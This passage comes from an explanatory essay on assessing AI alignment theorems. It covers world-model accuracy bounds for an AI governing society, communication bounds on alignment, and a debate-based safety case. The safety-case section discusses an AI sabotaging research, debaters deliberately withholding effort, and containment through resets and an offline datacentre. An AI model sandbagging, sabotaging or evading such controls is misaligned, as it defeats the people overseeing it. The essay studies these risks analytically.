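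This is an advance, but it covers only what the checking program can verify. The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems, so it doesn't apply if those problems were in the pretraining data.

A developer who only wants to know a model's error rate can more simply measure it on test data that nobody used to build or choose the model. The bound then doesn't depend on the model's description length. With 10,000 such examples, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence, however large the model is. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why large models generalise at all.

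### How accurate a model of society would have to be

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) study an AI that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. Every individual assigns a utility to each state of society, and a formula combines these utilities into a welfare score. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, from any state, its expected discounted total welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

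The AI plans with a world model of society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a probably approximately aligned policy exists if, for every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones is below

ε²(1 − γ)⁶/(8ΔU²),

where ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so that total welfare lies between 0 and 10. To stay within 1 of the best policy, the divergence must be below 0.000000125. If an outcome really has a 50% chance, the model has to put it between 49.975% and 50.025%.

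The last column of the table shows how many times we would have to observe an action in a given state to make the standard error as small as the permitted error.

| Discount factor | Tolerated loss, as a share of the range of total welfare | Permitted error in a 50% chance (percentage points) | Observations of each action in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.6 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.125 | 160,000 |
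| 0.9 | 10% | 0.025 | 4 million |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.00025 | 40 billion |

No government can try a tax rate four million times in the same circumstances. The premise also fails completely if the model assigns zero probability to any kind of event that can happen, because the KL divergence is then infinite.

The planning method in the proof is equally infeasible. It simulates possible futures. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and only two available actions, it has to look at least 64 steps ahead and simulate more than 10⁵⁰⁰ transitions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy "computable" because this number doesn't depend on how many states society can be in.

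Part of the strictness comes from this method. An agent that could plan perfectly with its world model would lose at most 1 if every set of predicted probabilities was within half a percentage point of the truth in total variation. That requirement is 20 times looser, but estimating a 50% chance that precisely would still take about 10,000 observations of each action in each state.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that such policies are unlikely to serve as a primary tool for social decisions, so they use a weaker notion instead. A *safe* policy avoids actions that would probably lead to a state from which even the best policy can't achieve a welfare of at least ω. To make any AI system safe in this sense, they block every action whose estimated value is below a threshold, which rises with the error in the world model.

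Suppose we want to guarantee a welfare of at least 5 out of 10. With a perfect model and unlimited simulation, an action passes if its estimated value is at least 5.5. If the model can misjudge a 50% chance by one percentage point, the threshold rises to 7.5. If it can be off by 2.5 points, the threshold is 10.5, which is above the maximum welfare, so no action can pass. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor world model will make the system refuse to act. Refusing is acceptable only if someone else can take over, since leaving a society without decisions can also harm it.

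### How many bits does alignment take?

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs about which of D possible situations they are in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of the value of each of M objectives differ by at most ε.

Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always achieve this, but that in the worst case they need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For a natural class of protocols, the minimum is about MN²D bits. For agents with limited computing power, the requirement can grow exponentially with D. He concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable.

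Whether that follows depends on the values of M and D. With one human, one AI, ε = 0.01 and 1,000 objectives, the first bound is about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text, ignoring constant factors. The bound becomes impractically large only when M is enormous, for instance if every situation needs its own objective. If situations differ in 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ of them.

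The second bound grows much faster. For a single objective that can depend in any way on 20 yes-or-no features, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For 50 features, it is more than 10¹⁵ bits.

In an online discussion of the result, one reader objected that language models may already have most of this information. Human values could be complex and fragile yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining text, in which case we would only have to give the model a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that a pointer is just a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and that constructing it requires distinguishing between them during pretraining, so the lower bound applies at whatever stage the model acquires the bits. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier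 to acquire than others.

Both claims are correct. Nayebi's theorem counts the bits but doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain, so it can't show that alignment is difficult if pretraining supplies them anyway. But 10¹⁵ bits would satisfy the second bound only up to about 47 yes-or-no features, even if every bit of the text were about human values. The disagreement is about whether human values have enough structure to make D effectively small, which the theorem doesn't address. Another reader suggested that Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents might help find such structure.

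### Writing the claim

Claims such as "aligned policies exist" or "alignment is intractable" don't show which numbers the conclusion depends on. A usable claim states which premises the theorem keeps exact, which it relaxes, and by how much. It also gives the bound at stated values, the margin, what has been measured and on which systems, and what remains unchecked.

To fill this in for Berdoz and Wattenhofer, we still need an upper limit on the margin. Suppose that welfare is 1 a year until society collapses and 0 afterwards. The world model assigns two programmes the same 3.5% yearly chance of collapse, but the true chances are 2.6% and 4.4%. The largest KL divergence between the true and modelled chances is about 0.0013. A planner can't tell from this model which programme is better, and picking the wrong one loses 1.04, just over the tolerance.

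| Part of the claim | Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem |
|---|---|
| Premises kept exact | People's preferences never change. They can evaluate complete states of society and report utilities within a fixed range. The next state depends only on the current state and action. |
| Premises relaxed | The world model may be wrong, measured by the largest KL divergence over all states and actions. A sample of people and simulated futures may replace the whole population and the true averages. |
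| Bound at stated values | With utilities from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1 out of 10 if the divergence is below 0.000000125. |
| Margin | Between 0.000000125 (from the proof) and 0.0013 (from the two programmes). |
| Measured | Nothing. The work is theoretical. |
| Not checked | How accurate any existing model of a society is, and whether reported utilities reflect people's interests. |

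The two limits on the margin differ by a factor of about 10,000, so a better proof could make the theorem much more useful. But even at the upper limit, the model must be accurate enough to distinguish a 2.6% chance of collapse from a 3.5% chance. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that we can measure a world model's accuracy exactly only if we already know the true model, so in practice we would have to use a cautious estimate.

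### Safety cases as lists of premises

Engineers in some safety-critical industries already write claims in a similar form. A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system will be safe in its intended setting. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The AI is trained with prover-estimator debate, and the safety case rests on four claims.

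| Claim | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | They are not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| Debaters this close to their best strategies give few wrong answers | Honest arguments are stable enough for the protocol, and human judgments are reliable on the questions that reach them |
| The error rate stays low during use | Training continues on new questions and corrects any drift |
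| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | No small number of decisions can do much damage |

According to the sketch, a developer could gather evidence for the first claim by freezing one debater, Alice, and continuing to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies during training. Other suggestions include training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and that a strong argument based on the sketch isn't currently possible.

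The argument for the fourth claim relies on the setting. One copy of the AI answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developers reset it. The total loss compared with an aligned system grows in proportion to the most harm one decision can do, the number of decisions before retraining, and the square root of the total number of decisions. If one decision can do at most 1 unit of harm and retraining happens every 100 decisions, the total loss over a million decisions is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The average loss per decision is then 0.1, and it falls as the number of decisions grows. The argument fails if a single decision can be catastrophic.

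According to the sketch, Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases differ too much from established practice. They tend to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas safety engineers use safety cases to deal with hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism matters for theorems too, because a premise that held when tested may fail after the next round of training.

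### Are exact theorems worth having?

Exact theorems can expose mistakes that are hard to see in informal arguments. The informal claim that a robot unsure of what we want will let us switch it off leaves out how quickly the margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, which the off-switch theorem shows. Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the resampling argument because they were trying to use it as a step in a larger proof. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem shows that the main obstacle is the accuracy of the world model, which could easily be missed in a general discussion of AI government.

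Idealisation can strengthen a negative result. Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for perfectly rational agents who communicate without noise, it will be at least as hard for real ones. This holds if the problem stays the same. But his lower bounds also assume the worst possible objectives and beliefs, and alignment may be easier with real ones. We therefore have to check whether each idealisation makes the problem easier or harder.

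Readers may trust a claim because of a theorem that doesn't support it. For example, readers of the power-seeking theorems could mistake a count of reward functions for a forecast about trained systems. Rechecking the proofs would not have revealed this mistake, because the proofs were correct. An exact theorem is good evidence about how concepts are related, but it becomes evidence about a particular system only when someone has filled in the rest of the table.

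A referee can put these questions to any alignment theorem:

- Which premises are hidden in the definitions?
- For each relaxed premise, what is the distance, and does it limit the worst case or an average?
- What is the bound for a system that exists, and how does it compare with random guessing or doing nothing?
- What is the smallest known departure that makes the conclusion fail?
- How could someone measure the departure, and how many observations would it take?
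- Will the agent's own choices lead it to the situations where the errors are largest?
- Does the conclusion concern the behaviour we care about, or only something that usually accompanies it?
- If the theorem is an impossibility result, how large do its quantities have to be before it matters, and does it survive a small tolerance for error?
- Would the abstract still be accurate if it included the numbers?
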